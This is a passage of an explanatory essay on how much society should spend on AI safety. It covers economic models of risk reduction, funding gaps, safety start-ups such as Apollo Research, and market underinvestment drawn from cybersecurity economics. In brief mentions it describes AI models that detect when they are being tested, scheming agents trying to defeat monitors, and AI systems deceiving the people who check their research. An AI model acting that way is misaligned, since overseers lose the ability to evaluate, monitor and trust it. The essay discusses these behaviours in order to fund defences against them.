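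| Spending can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Life valued at $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| Danger comes after 5 years instead of 10 | 16.9 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Recommended spending on AI safety is highest when the spending is moderately effective. If it does little to reduce risk, it is a poor use of money, and if it is very effective, a smaller sum is enough.

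Jones also ran the model ten million times with assumptions drawn at random, for example a starting risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The recommended share averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was very low and spending did little to reduce it. When Jones allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

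### Does the result hold up?

The large percentages are hard to reconcile with the other numbers in Jones's March 2025 draft. At the baseline, each American would give up 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years, or about $134,000. In return, the risk of extinction would fall from 1% to 0.67%. If removing a full percentage point is worth $100,000, removing a third of one is worth about $33,000, roughly a quarter of what it would cost.

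The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending against income over ten years but the value of life against a single year's consumption, so it counts ten years of sacrifice as roughly one. With matching units, the baseline wouldn't justify spending anything. Spending a full year's output, $85,000 per person, would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, worth $25,000. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The averages from the random runs have the same problem because they come from the same model.

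This weakens the case for spending 8% or 16% of society's output, but not the underlying idea. Jones uses a 1% risk, but in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At a 5% risk, the first dollar would buy about two dollars' worth of safety even if nothing else in the baseline changed.

He also makes a very pessimistic assumption about how effective small sums are. On his curve, the first $1 billion removes only about one part in 40,000 of the removable risk. One good method for detecting deception in AI models could plausibly do much better, and might cost less than that to develop. Both estimates are guesses, because nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes.

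A break-even calculation finds how much spending would have to reduce the chance of extinction to be worth the cost, without guessing how much it actually would. US output is about $29 trillion, or $85,000 for each of about 340 million Americans, so 1% of it is about $290 billion. Spending that much every year for ten years would cost $8,500 per person. At $10 million per life, and without discounting, the spending would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.085 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.915%. An extra $10 billion a year over the same period would need a reduction of only 0.003 percentage points. Someone who doubts that $290 billion a year would be well spent could therefore still support several times today's spending. Counting lives outside the United States would strengthen the case for spending more.

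Another economic model also gives high figures, but for AI that is certain to be safe. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate the share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, in exchange for such AI. They find that the planner would pay at least 10%, even with estimates of risk as low as those of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks fears of catastrophe are exaggerated. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But nobody can sell complete safety, and the same planner might be right to pay very little for a safety measure that probably wouldn't work.

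### Estimates from the developers' side

A better estimate would add up the costs of particular defences, such as securing every large data centre against foreign intelligence services or stockpiling protective equipment for an engineered pandemic. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI, by the Financial Times's count after their first-quarter results. If top-grade security added 5% to the price of a data centre, which is purely an assumption, it would add about $36 billion to that spending.

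Some researchers have instead proposed setting safety spending as a share of developers' own budgets. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites an appeal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. He also notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much more capable than people. By these standards, the 6% that Anthropic reported is low. At the company's 2026 rate of spending, raising it to a third would increase annual spending on computing for safety from roughly $700 million to about $4 billion. The one-third figure is a judgment about priorities, and neither share is based on an estimate of how much risk it would remove.

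### The gap in dollars

The table compares these sums with 1% of US output because Jones argues for at least that much under most of his assumptions, and because the break-even test is easy to apply to it. The 1% figure is a benchmark, and the right amount could be much higher or lower.

| Item | Dollars a year | Share of yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $0.09 billion | 0.03% |
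| Tuna and Moskovitz, all causes, fiscal 2025 | over $0.6 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's computing for safety, 2026 (rough estimate) | $0.7 billion | 0.2% |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes, planned for 2026 | at least $1 billion | 0.3% |
| UK AI assurance, value added, 2024 | $1.3 billion | 0.4% |
| US AI assurance, value added, 2024 (crude ceiling) | under $10 billion | under 3.5% |
| **1% of US output** | **$290 billion** | **100%** |
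| Capital spending planned by four companies, 2026 | $725 billion | 250% |
| 5% of US output, Jones's headline figure | $1,450 billion | 500% |

Adding up every row above the yardstick in the table, plus an assumed $700 million each for OpenAI, Google and Meta, gives a generous total of about $16 billion, or about an eighteenth of the yardstick. But that total includes malaria nets, pharmaceutical compliance and community grants. A strict total, limited to Anthropic's safety computing and the UK institute, is about $0.8 billion. That is less than a three-hundredth of the yardstick, though it leaves out the other developers and all the donors. The true gap is probably between these two, and it would be wider if the yardstick included the output of other countries that AI could harm.

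The Indian newspaper DT Next put spending far lower, at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. That is about $87 million if the justified amount is 1% of US output, or $435 million if it is 5%. Both sums now look too small, since Anthropic's computing for safety alone probably costs more than either.

The comparison with capital spending is less uncertain. The four companies' plans come to about 45 times even the generous total. A large difference is natural, just as a building costs far more than its fire alarms, and it doesn't prove that AI defence is inadequate. But the plans do show that the technology industry can raise money on the scale of the yardstick when investors expect a return.

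### Limits other than money

An extra $290 billion next year would not buy 290 times as much safety as an extra $1 billion, partly because some of the necessary methods don't exist yet. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors of a "significant limitation" in its ability to assess safety, because a model may detect that it is being tested. Solving this problem requires new ideas rather than more tests of the same kind, and extra money produces new ideas only slowly and unreliably.

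Even ordinary assurance lacks agreed methods. DSIT found in 2024 that Britain had no system for checking whether assurance tools work and no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance. It cited a World Privacy Forum review of AI governance tools, which found that more than 38% mentioned, recommended or used measures that could cause harm. A sudden increase in demand would benefit sellers of bad tools as well as sellers of good ones.

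Skilled people are also scarce. If a specialist costs $1 million a year, including computing power and support, $290 billion would pay for 290,000 specialists. Brundage and colleagues counted only a few hundred at non-profits and government institutes, so reaching that number would mean training several hundred newcomers for every experienced person. Some could come from software security, biology or statistics, but they would need supervisors, and there are very few. Higher salaries help individual organisations recruit but do little at first to increase the total number of specialists, because a non-profit that hires a researcher from Anthropic adds nobody to the field. KQED describes charities preparing to expand in time for the new donations, and safety groups will have to do the same.

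Outside groups also need access to the models, and donors cannot buy that access for them. DSIT found that assurance suppliers cannot develop suitable tools without access to AI models and the process of building them. It suggested that this may explain why AI developers are the largest group of suppliers in Britain. Inside the developers, safety researchers compete for computer chips that are in short supply. According to Tom's Hardware, customer demand at Anthropic has consistently exceeded the company's computing capacity.

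Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats this competition for chips as the main problem. In his model, a developer divides a growing stock of computing power, initially giving 50% to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts in 18 months. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later danger, so early work is worth more than the same work done late, which cannot undo harm a dangerous model has already caused.

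Gan then lets the developer move computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder version. These figures follow from assumed risks, many taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he doesn't present them as predictions. In both versions of the model, a large and well-timed increase in safety research still leaves more than half of the original risk of catastrophe.

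The developer can instead take the computing power from capability research. Customers lose here too, because better models arrive later, but safety knowledge has more time to accumulate before each new level of capability. Which choice harms customers less depends mainly on how much the finished research would improve their service. Gan calculates that taking the computing power from capability research would harm customers less at Anthropic, where at least 73% of spending on computing goes to something other than serving paying customers. If he is right, Anthropic, the developer that most openly worries about speed, could improve safety with the least harm to its customers by slowing down, but outside donors cannot make that decision about priorities for it.

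AI may loosen some of these limits by doing part of the work. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. At that rate, a guardrail or automated code review that costs $1 million to run this year might cost less than $80,000 next year, if it doesn't need a better model.

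AI is also learning to do research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had almost mastered the test. Reproducing a result is much easier than having an original idea, but it takes up a good deal of researchers' time. Safety's share of the research done by AI is 12%, twice the overall 6%, which suggests that Anthropic already relies on AI labour somewhat more for safety than for other research. A few hundred specialists would be much less of a bottleneck if each directed dozens of capable agents.

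Counting on this poses two problems. If AI systems might deceive people, safety research done by AI needs especially careful checking by the same scarce experts. Attackers also benefit from lower prices. A defence that was good enough against last year's models gets cheaper every month, but defenders have to cope with this year's models, and the newest models remain expensive.

Software security already shows how cheap AI labour can shift a bottleneck, in this case from finding flaws to repairing them. Epoch AI counted about 2,500 serious software flaws disclosed by major organisations in July 2026, roughly five times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding them. Defenders are better off knowing about these flaws if they repair them before attackers exploit them. A hospital that learns of a hundred faults in its equipment still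 needs someone to install the repairs, and it may have to switch off machines that patients are using.

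## Why run safety work as a business rather than a charity?

Early in 2026 two non-profit research groups, Apollo Research and Luthien, set out to become public benefit corporations. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wanted to grow faster than it thought a charity could. Luthien complained that grant cycles moved more slowly than its market. It was also still waiting for the American tax authorities to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible. Another reason was that it had joined the second batch of Seldon Lab, an accelerator that takes only for-profit companies.

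A charity can charge for its work, but it can't sell shares. A company can raise money by selling shares and can pay its staff partly in them, but it must then try to make a profit for its investors. The dispute over safety companies is mostly about whether the benefits of having investors and customers outweigh the obligations to them.

### What investors offer

Investors have far more money than donors. In *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, Apart Research, which Esben Kran co-directs, put investment in AI development at more than $67 billion a year, nearly 270 times the $250 million for AI safety. Apart thinks safety groups could close some of this gap by selling protection, and that companies are suited to a task as large as defending a country's infrastructure because they can grow to match it.

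The figures are several years old. A more serious problem, which a reader pointed out, is that much of the $67 billion already pays for reliability, security, monitoring and similar work. Apart replied that the reader was completely right, and that its main complaint was that safety groups make too little use of markets. This is a significant concession, because if AI companies already pay for the safety work that helps them sell, the neglected work is the kind that doesn't, and a start-up can't easily survive on that.

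Investors can provide large sums quickly, but the amount of money in venture funds is a poor guide to how much safety companies could raise. A fund will back a safety company only if its product might earn a very large return. Flapping Airplanes, a young AI research company, raised $180 million in one round, more than eighty times the $2.2 million grant that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended for Apollo when it was a non-profit. But Flapping Airplanes develops AI rather than protection from it. Donors may also have much more to give soon, if the fortunes made at Anthropic and OpenAI reach charities.

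A company can also attract people who would not join a charity. AE Studio, a consultancy that works on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), argues in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* that the field has too few entrepreneurs. It expects a successful start-up to produce an experienced team, and founders with money and judgement to invest in the next one. It also welcomes "mercenaries", as long as somebody can check whether they deliver what they promised.

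For severe risks, that condition is hard to meet. A customer can check whether a guardrail blocks a known attack, but nobody can yet check reliably whether a tool would catch a model that hides its intentions. In *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, also raises the problem of expertise. He thinks a well-funded firm would struggle to build good tools without anyone who has spent years on these risks. More founders would help only if some of them already understood the subject or hired people who did.

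AI safety charities depend on very few donors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, its founder's charitable fund failed too. The fund had granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in about six months, and groups counting on more had to look for other funding. A company that loses one investor can approach dozens of others. However, a company that sells to frontier developers has only a handful of important customers, and may depend on one of them as much as any charity depends on its largest donor. Guardrail firms with hundreds of business customers avoid this problem, but their work is often the least related to the most severe risks.

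### What customers teach, and what they want

Some research groups spend years on work that impresses funders and fellow researchers but that nobody uses. A company that makes something useless finds out sooner, because it runs out of money. AE Studio therefore advises people who can't tell whether they are making progress on alignment as a whole to choose a smaller problem and let customers judge the result. It admits in a footnote that customers are only an indirect guide to the founder's real goal, because they reveal what society believes to be useful, which can be wrong.

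Selling a product also puts research to use. A paper on detecting hijacked AI agents protects no one until an engineer builds a detector, which a company can then install for every customer. A request to an agent to book a flight may pass through the travel firm's software, a guardrail and a monitoring service before it reaches the developer's model, and a company can add a check at each step.

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston gives examples from his own investments. Ralston used to run the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and now runs the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF). SAIF has invested in Lucid Computing, which sells cryptographic proof of where in the world an AI model is running, and Chimera Cybersecurity, which uses AI to protect small businesses from digital attacks as they happen.

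Hobbhahn adds that a product in wide use provides data on real failures, which researchers would otherwise struggle to get. A reader who was thinking of building a similar product liked the idea but pointed out that the most instructive examples of misbehaviour may contain a customer's private code, so the company can't simply publish them for other researchers.

The main objection to running safety work as a business is that customers distort an organisation's aims more than donors do, so a company's extra money only speeds up the wrong work. A charity does what its funders think is important, but people who give to AI safety usually want the world to be safer, so they pull the charity towards their opinion of how to achieve that. Customers usually want their own problem solved. A bank that buys monitoring software wants to stop its agents from leaking account details, and it has no particular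 reason to pay extra for a monitor that could also recognise an agent plotting against its developer.

The objection is sound where the customer's problem differs from the public's, but donors aren't always good judges of safety work either. A donor can mean well without knowing whether a research programme works, and yearly grant reports are a poor substitute for complaints from people who use the result every day. There is also an exception for research so expensive that only a few donors could pay for it. If they all refuse, the group has to find investors or give up.

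### Hobbhahn's test for a safety product

Hobbhahn accepts that market incentives can ruin a safety organisation, and tries to identify the products for which they wouldn't. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that can carry out safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. He defines an AGI safety product as one that makes such systems safer and also makes a profit. It should speed up safety work more than it speeds up AI in general, there should be a clear reason to expect it to help with AGI and not only with today's models, and it should make advanced agents safer to use. Improving it for customers should also improve safety at the frontier.

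The last requirement is the hardest to meet, and it excludes many products that safety companies sell. A company might improve a retailer's chatbot filter every month without learning how to control a more capable model. Hobbhahn thinks five fields could qualify: automated evaluation, monitoring and control of agents, interpretability, red teaming, and computer security for AI. His examples include Goodfire, Irregular and Gray Swan.

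His argument also depends on lessons from today's customers still applying to AGI. He expects AGI to come from a version of current methods, with larger training runs and better memory. If so, evaluation tools will need adapting rather than replacing, and monitors can still read what agents do, since agents will still write code and send messages in English even if their private reasoning becomes unreadable.

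The problems must also overlap, and he thinks they sometimes do. An access-control system that stops a dishonest employee from copying files can also restrict a disobedient AI agent. A company could build a well-calibrated monitor to catch leaked passwords and later use it to look for sabotage. Leaks are common, so the company can improve the monitor quickly even though sabotage is rare for now.

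Most of Hobbhahn's case rests on this transfer, which he calls "load-bearing". He doesn't expect to convince anyone who thinks AI safety depends on a breakthrough in theory. A more practical weakness is that a monitor refined for years on accidents, such as an AI agent leaking a password, may work badly against a scheming agent that might be trying to defeat it.

Hobbhahn bases his argument for scale on automation. If AI can design a test, run it on a model, study the results and write a better test, with a person checking only occasionally, the amount of testing depends mainly on how much computing power the organisation can buy. Hobbhahn admits that such systems still needed too much human help when he was writing, but he expected an organisation to be able to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. Speed matters once a small version works,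 and he guesses that venture capital moves faster than philanthropy on average.

The range is roughly five to fifty times Open Philanthropy's grant to Apollo, so the worry about charities is reasonable. But large donors can give that much, and Redwood Research, still a non-profit, has a $36 million grant. Hobbhahn himself wants philanthropists to pay for automated work that mainly produces research, and investors to pay for work with a clear business case. The need for scale is therefore a reason to raise more money quickly, and it favours a company only when somebody will buy what the computing power produces.

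If these products are profitable, people who care only about profit might build them anyway, so people motivated by safety could do something else. Hobbhahn replies that markets often need someone to create them, and that this one might take years to appear by itself. He also thinks a catastrophic risk has to be prevented the first time. A company that waits for customers to complain will act too late, so someone there needs a theory in advance of what could go wrong.

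He still thinks theoretical research and most work on AI governance (rules and institutions for controlling AI) should stay in non-profits or in teams without profit targets, because pressure to make money would turn that work into something else. Some useful research could support a small consultancy but would never interest investors. He also worries about his own motives, since a founder can nearly always find a reason why the more profitable choice will help safety in the end. He thinks monitoring is the best candidate for an AGI safety product, though he wrote in January that nobody had verified this in practice.

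He proposes that a funder pay a team to explore an idea for six months before the team chooses a legal form. The money would become an investment in a new company if the idea turns out to be a viable product, and a donation to a non-profit if not.

### Apollo's change of form

Apollo Research (2026) announced its own change from non-profit to company on 20 January. It had previously operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers donations for a group. The new company's first investors included the venture firm 50Y and SAIF, so Ralston, too, has money in the example that Hobbhahn's argument is meant to justify. The company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Without a payment, private investors would have received donor-funded work for free.

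Apollo still takes donations, which support its governance work and part of its research, while a separate team develops products. It left the future of the old non-profit open, but promised to spend the non-profit's remaining funds on its original mission.

In late November 2026, Apollo Research's *About Apollo* described the company as a public benefit corporation. It sells Watcher, a tool that looks for dangerous behaviour by AI coding agents. People still sometimes describe Apollo as a non-profit, perhaps because METR and Transluce, which often appear beside it in the news, are non-profits.

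Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes Watcher as having two parts. One monitors an agent as it works and can block an action or steer the agent back to its task. The other examines past sessions so that a security team can see what went wrong and change its rules. The monitors look for both scheming and immediate problems, such as leaked secrets and agents that exceed their instructions. Apollo says it will publish its findings so that frontier developers can improve their own monitors.

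### Could safety products speed up AI?

Some critics think that only AI's faults are holding it back. Companies hesitate to give an agent access to their payroll because the agent might do something stupid with it. A good monitor would reassure them, so they would use more AI, and developers would then have more money to build stronger models. One reader of Hobbhahn's essay asked whether a so-called safety monitor might simply be a tool that makes AI reliable enough for business.

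Apollo's side answered that a monitor might well make AI more useful commercially, but was unlikely to advance the frontier, where hundreds of people already work full-time on making models more capable. AE Studio makes much the same point about alignment start-ups in general. In its survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% rejected the statement that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities. This shows that most of them oppose a blanket ban, but not that the effect on capabilities is small.

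These replies address a start-up's direct technical contribution better than its effect on demand. Ralston tells investors that safety creates trust, and that without it the acceleration everybody wants will stall. If he is right, successful safety companies will speed up the use of AI, both directly and by helping developers earn more money. That could still be worthwhile if their products remove more danger than the extra growth adds. But a founder who tells investors that AI needs safety to grow can't consistently tell worried colleagues that safety has a negligible effect on growth.

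The danger is greatest for firms that automate research, because AI that is good at safety research will probably be good at other AI research too. *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* is by a founder who works at Coordinal Research, which wants AI to do safety research. He had gone back and forth for three years on whether to start a company, and sometimes the same person gave him opposite verdicts on the same idea a month apart. When he wrote the piece, Coordinal was leaning towards becoming a non-profit.

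### Do safety companies keep to their missions?

Hobbhahn describes three ways a company can be "pulled sideways". Developers who buy safety evaluations may offer more money for capability tests or training environments. A firm's monitors may sell better for measuring how well agents perform. Or the firm may slide towards ordinary business customers, like the imagined organisation in his reply to Ho.

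Critics of safety companies usually cite OpenAI. It began as a non-profit in 2015, added a for-profit arm four years later and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025 (*There's a bigger story in the OpenAI for-profit news*, 2025). Along the way it dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its American tax filings. According to AE Studio, OpenAI also never gave its safety team the resources it had promised. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reports, and cited about 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face hack. A court has yet to test these claims, but together with the broken promise on resources they make OpenAI the best-documented case of drift.

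Anthropic is harder to classify. Its founders wanted to make AI safer, and it now competes to build the most capable models, which some critics regard as itself a drift from that aim. But early in 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand to remove limits on how the military could use its models, even though this put a $200 million contract at risk. It also released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, so that they could fix software flaws before attackers found them. In both cases it gave up possible sales, at least in the short run.

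That restraint now faces a harder test because Anthropic has public shareholders. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, an IBTimes UK article relaying Axios reporting from November 2026, describes employees who say they fear their leaders will put profit before safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic's shares traded below their IPO price on the day the report came out.

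Both companies build frontier models, which most AI safety companies don't. In the discussion of the Coordinal founder's essay, one commenter first claimed that every company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then narrowed the claim to general-purpose frontier AI companies. The narrower claim is still disputable, but it fits the evidence better. OpenAI's history shows what can happen when a safety-minded organisation joins the race to build AI, but it is a poor guide to firms that sell AI monitoring tools.

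Apollo is a closer test, and so far it seems to have kept to its mission. On 5 February 2026, sixteen days after announcing its change of form, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A firm that cared only about keeping a developer happy could have given cautious reassurance. By May it had made evaluations, which developers already wanted, its second research priority, behind the study of whether future models will have misaligned aims by default and whether training can remove them. Few companies would pay for that research.

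The strongest evidence that Apollo Research does not put revenue first comes from its pilot with OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presented the right to explain publicly what limited its work as an essential part of the deal. Apollo used that right less than three weeks later. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project, possibly so far that Apollo could not determine whether the models might act against users. This is Apollo's side of the story, but Apollo was still willing to criticise one of the most important companies in its market.

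However, Apollo plans to offer Watcher first to companies that develop or use the most advanced agents, then adapt it for a broader market. That is close to the shift towards ordinary businesses that Hobbhahn warns about. It would count as drift only if customers' wishes began to determine the research, and Apollo has been a company for less than a year. A better test will come when a large customer wants help from the engineers currently working on scheming.

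Commercial pressure can also draw companies into safety work. Alice started out protecting online platforms but has become an AI safety company, because developers pay it to red-team frontier models.

### What a public benefit charter enforces

Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI's for-profit arm and Luthien's new company, requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter. The law doesn't say how much weight each deserves. If the directors inform themselves and have no conflict of interest, courts will uphold almost any balance that a sensible person could defend.

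Outsiders, such as former donors or members of the public harmed by the product, can't enforce the purpose. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. The company must report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it doesn't need an independent audit. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove the purpose altogether.

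The charter therefore mainly protects directors who turn down a profitable contract on safety grounds. It doesn't oblige them to turn it down. A reader of Hobbhahn's essay doubted that Apollo needed this protection, since managers of ordinary companies can usually defend an unprofitable decision as good for the business in the long run, and thought the charter might put off investors. A founder of Fulcrum Research, a safety start-up with the same kind of charter, replied that none of its early investors had seemed to care, which suggests that they didn't expect the charter to cost them much.

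Apollo Research has added a stronger protection by reserving the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that far, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders. Their mandate is to put the mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project. A mission director can ask awkward questions, see documents and resign in public. But with one seat in three, or two in six, the mission directors can't win a vote alone, and in January Apollo was still working on further safeguards.

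A commenter on the Coordinal founder's essay suggested a more radical device, in which a start-up sells someone an option to buy it for $1 billion. If the company later became worth $5 billion, the holder could buy it for $1 billion and keep the difference, so the founders and investors would gain nothing from growth beyond the first billion. This would remove some of the temptation to drift from its mission, but it would also remove the enormous gains that persuade venture funds to invest, so most founders who need venture capital couldn't use it.

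### The cybersecurity precedent

Ralston compares AI safety to aviation, where decades of work on safety made people willing to fly, and more closely to cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry. He gives no source, but the figure is plausible. Hobbhahn puts IT security at 5% to 10% of the IT market, so Ralston's figure would put the whole market at $3 trillion to $6 trillion. By the same ratio, customers who spent $1 trillion a year on AI would spend another $50 billion to $100 billion on making it safe. Hobbhahn warns that the share could be much lower if alignment proves easy, or much higher if safety concerns are the only thing preventing companies from using very capable AI.

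Cybersecurity has shown that customers will pay for protection on this scale. The $300 billion spent on it worldwide is equal to about 1% of American output, the yardstick for AI safety spending from Jones's model. Much of the demand arose because attacks hurt the companies that suffered them. When criminals encrypt a hospital's records and demand a ransom, the hospital can't treat patients normally until it recovers the records, so it has a strong reason to pay for security beforehand.

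When the damage from a breach fell on other people, many companies bought computer security because a law or a contract gave them little choice. A shop that lost its customers' card numbers in the 1990s could often keep quiet about it. From 2003 California required companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their unencrypted personal data, and other states followed, which made a theft embarrassing and expensive for the company as well. In 2004 the major card networks agreed on a common security standard and imposed it on businesses that handled card payments.

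It is less clear that all this spending reduced the harm. Victims reported $3.5 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2019 and more than $16 billion in 2024. Much of that was investment fraud and other deception of individuals, which a company's security software can do little to prevent, and people also had far more money and business online by 2024. Losses might have been much worse without the industry. Still, the precedent shows only that protection can become a huge business and that the internet economy can prosper alongside it, not that the danger is under control.

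Cybersecurity firms learn from constant attacks, most of which their customers survive. AI safety companies will be able to learn the same way from leaked passwords and hijacked agents, but not from a catastrophe that happens only once. Customers who have never seen such a catastrophe may not believe it is possible.

Ralston lists three dangers as "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions": existential threats from misaligned systems, irreversible authoritarian surveillance and the breakdown of a shared sense of reality. For these he wants public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. This is a large exception to the case for commercial safety work, because it includes the danger that led many people to work on AI safety.

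## Why might a market buy too little safety?

In all three of Ralston's exceptions, most of the people in danger are not the customers. Economists have studied this problem in computer security for more than two decades. In their models, a company can weigh its own risks sensibly and still leave everyone else badly protected.

### What a sensible firm spends

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. In their model, an attack that gets through costs the company $L$. If the company spends nothing extra, the attack gets through with probability $v$. Spending $z$ dollars lowers that probability to $S(z,v)$. Each dollar helps a little less than the one before, and no amount of money makes the information perfectly safe. The company chooses $z$ to make its expected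 loss and its spending, added together, as small as possible:

$$\min_z\; S(z,v)\,L+z .$$

At the best amount, $z^*$,

$$-\frac{\partial S(z^*,v)}{\partial z}\,L=1 .$$

The left-hand side is the expected loss that one more dollar spent on security prevents. The company gains by spending more only while this is above one.

The answer depends on how quickly money reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb tried two kinds of curve,

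$$S=\frac{v}{(\alpha z+1)^{\beta}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad S=v^{\alpha z+1},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (which is at least 1) measure how productive the spending is. For both kinds, the best amount is always less than $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss $vL$. A company that expects to lose $1 million should therefore spend less than $370,000 on preventing it.

The limit is lower still for the simplest curve, the first kind with $\beta=1$. The condition above then gives $\alpha z^*+1=\sqrt{\alpha vL}$. With $k=\alpha vL$, the company spends a fraction $(\sqrt{k}-1)/k$ of its expected loss, which peaks at 25% when $k=4$.

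With the second kind of curve, extremely vulnerable information can be so expensive to protect that the company should not buy extra security for it. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with $400,000 at stake, extra security is worth buying only if the vulnerability $v$ is between about 10% and 70%.

The 37% limit depends on the assumed curves and on the company already having basic security, so that new measures bring no fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because few decision-makers treat an enormous loss as if only its average mattered. It would therefore be a mistake to use the limit to set a budget for defence against engineered pandemics. The condition for the best amount to spend still applies to AI, and in that condition $L$ includes only what the company itself would lose.

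### Losses that fall on other people

In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to include what outsiders lose when a company's security fails. For society as a whole, the condition keeps the same form, but with the total loss in place of $L$.

Suppose a firm runs an AI agent that can log in to its clients' systems, and attackers have a 10% chance of hijacking it. A hijacking would cost the firm $10 million and other people $990 million. Assume that spending $z$ dollars on security lowers the chance of a hijacking from $v$ to $S=v/(1+az)$, the simplest curve, with $a$ equal to 1/100,000 per dollar, so that the first $100,000 halves the risk. Counting only its own loss, the firm does best when $1+az=\sqrt{10}$, which means spending about $216,000. Counting the full loss of $1 billion, the best choice satisfies $1+az=\sqrt{1{,}000}$, which means spending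 about $3.06 million.

| | Firm counts its own $10 million | Firm counts the full $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on security | $216,000 | $3.06 million |
| Remaining risk | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| Expected loss to everyone | $31.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Cost to the firm (spending plus its own expected loss) | $0.5 million | $3.1 million |

A firm stops spending on security when the last dollar prevents only one dollar of its own expected loss, even though that dollar prevents a hundred dollars of expected loss for everybody combined. Spending about $2.8 million more would prevent more than $28 million of expected harm, but it would leave the firm about $2.6 million worse off, and a competitor that didn't spend the money could charge less.

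The 2015 extension also shows that, for the same kinds of curve, the extra amount the firm should spend for society's sake is at most 37% of the outsiders' expected loss, or about $37 million here. The actual addition is far smaller, because on this curve a small amount of spending reduces the risk a lot. A market failure can therefore do great harm even when the missing protection would cost little.

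The White House Council of Economic Advisers called this problem "rational underinvestment" in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018). It is rational because the firm in the example has made no mistake, so a better risk consultant would not change its decision.

Computer security offers some evidence. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* compares how countries dealt with disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money better. A comparison of a few countries can't rule out every other explanation,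 but it suggests that AI defence shouldn't be judged only by the size of budgets.

Anderson also cites another economist's observation that people who would happily pay $100 to protect their own home computer are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same reasoning to AI companies, which have less reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where the victims suffer harm that neither the company nor its customer has to bear.

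### When several parties share a defence

In the discussion so far, the risk has depended on one firm's spending, but many defences depend on several parties at once. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, distinguishes three cases according to how the parties' efforts combine. Varian had programmers and system administrators in mind, but each case has a close match in AI.

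With total effort, protection depends on the sum of what everyone does. For example, if many companies build their AI agents with the same free software, every hour that any of them spends looking for flaws makes all of them safer. Varian shows that the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, while the others free ride.

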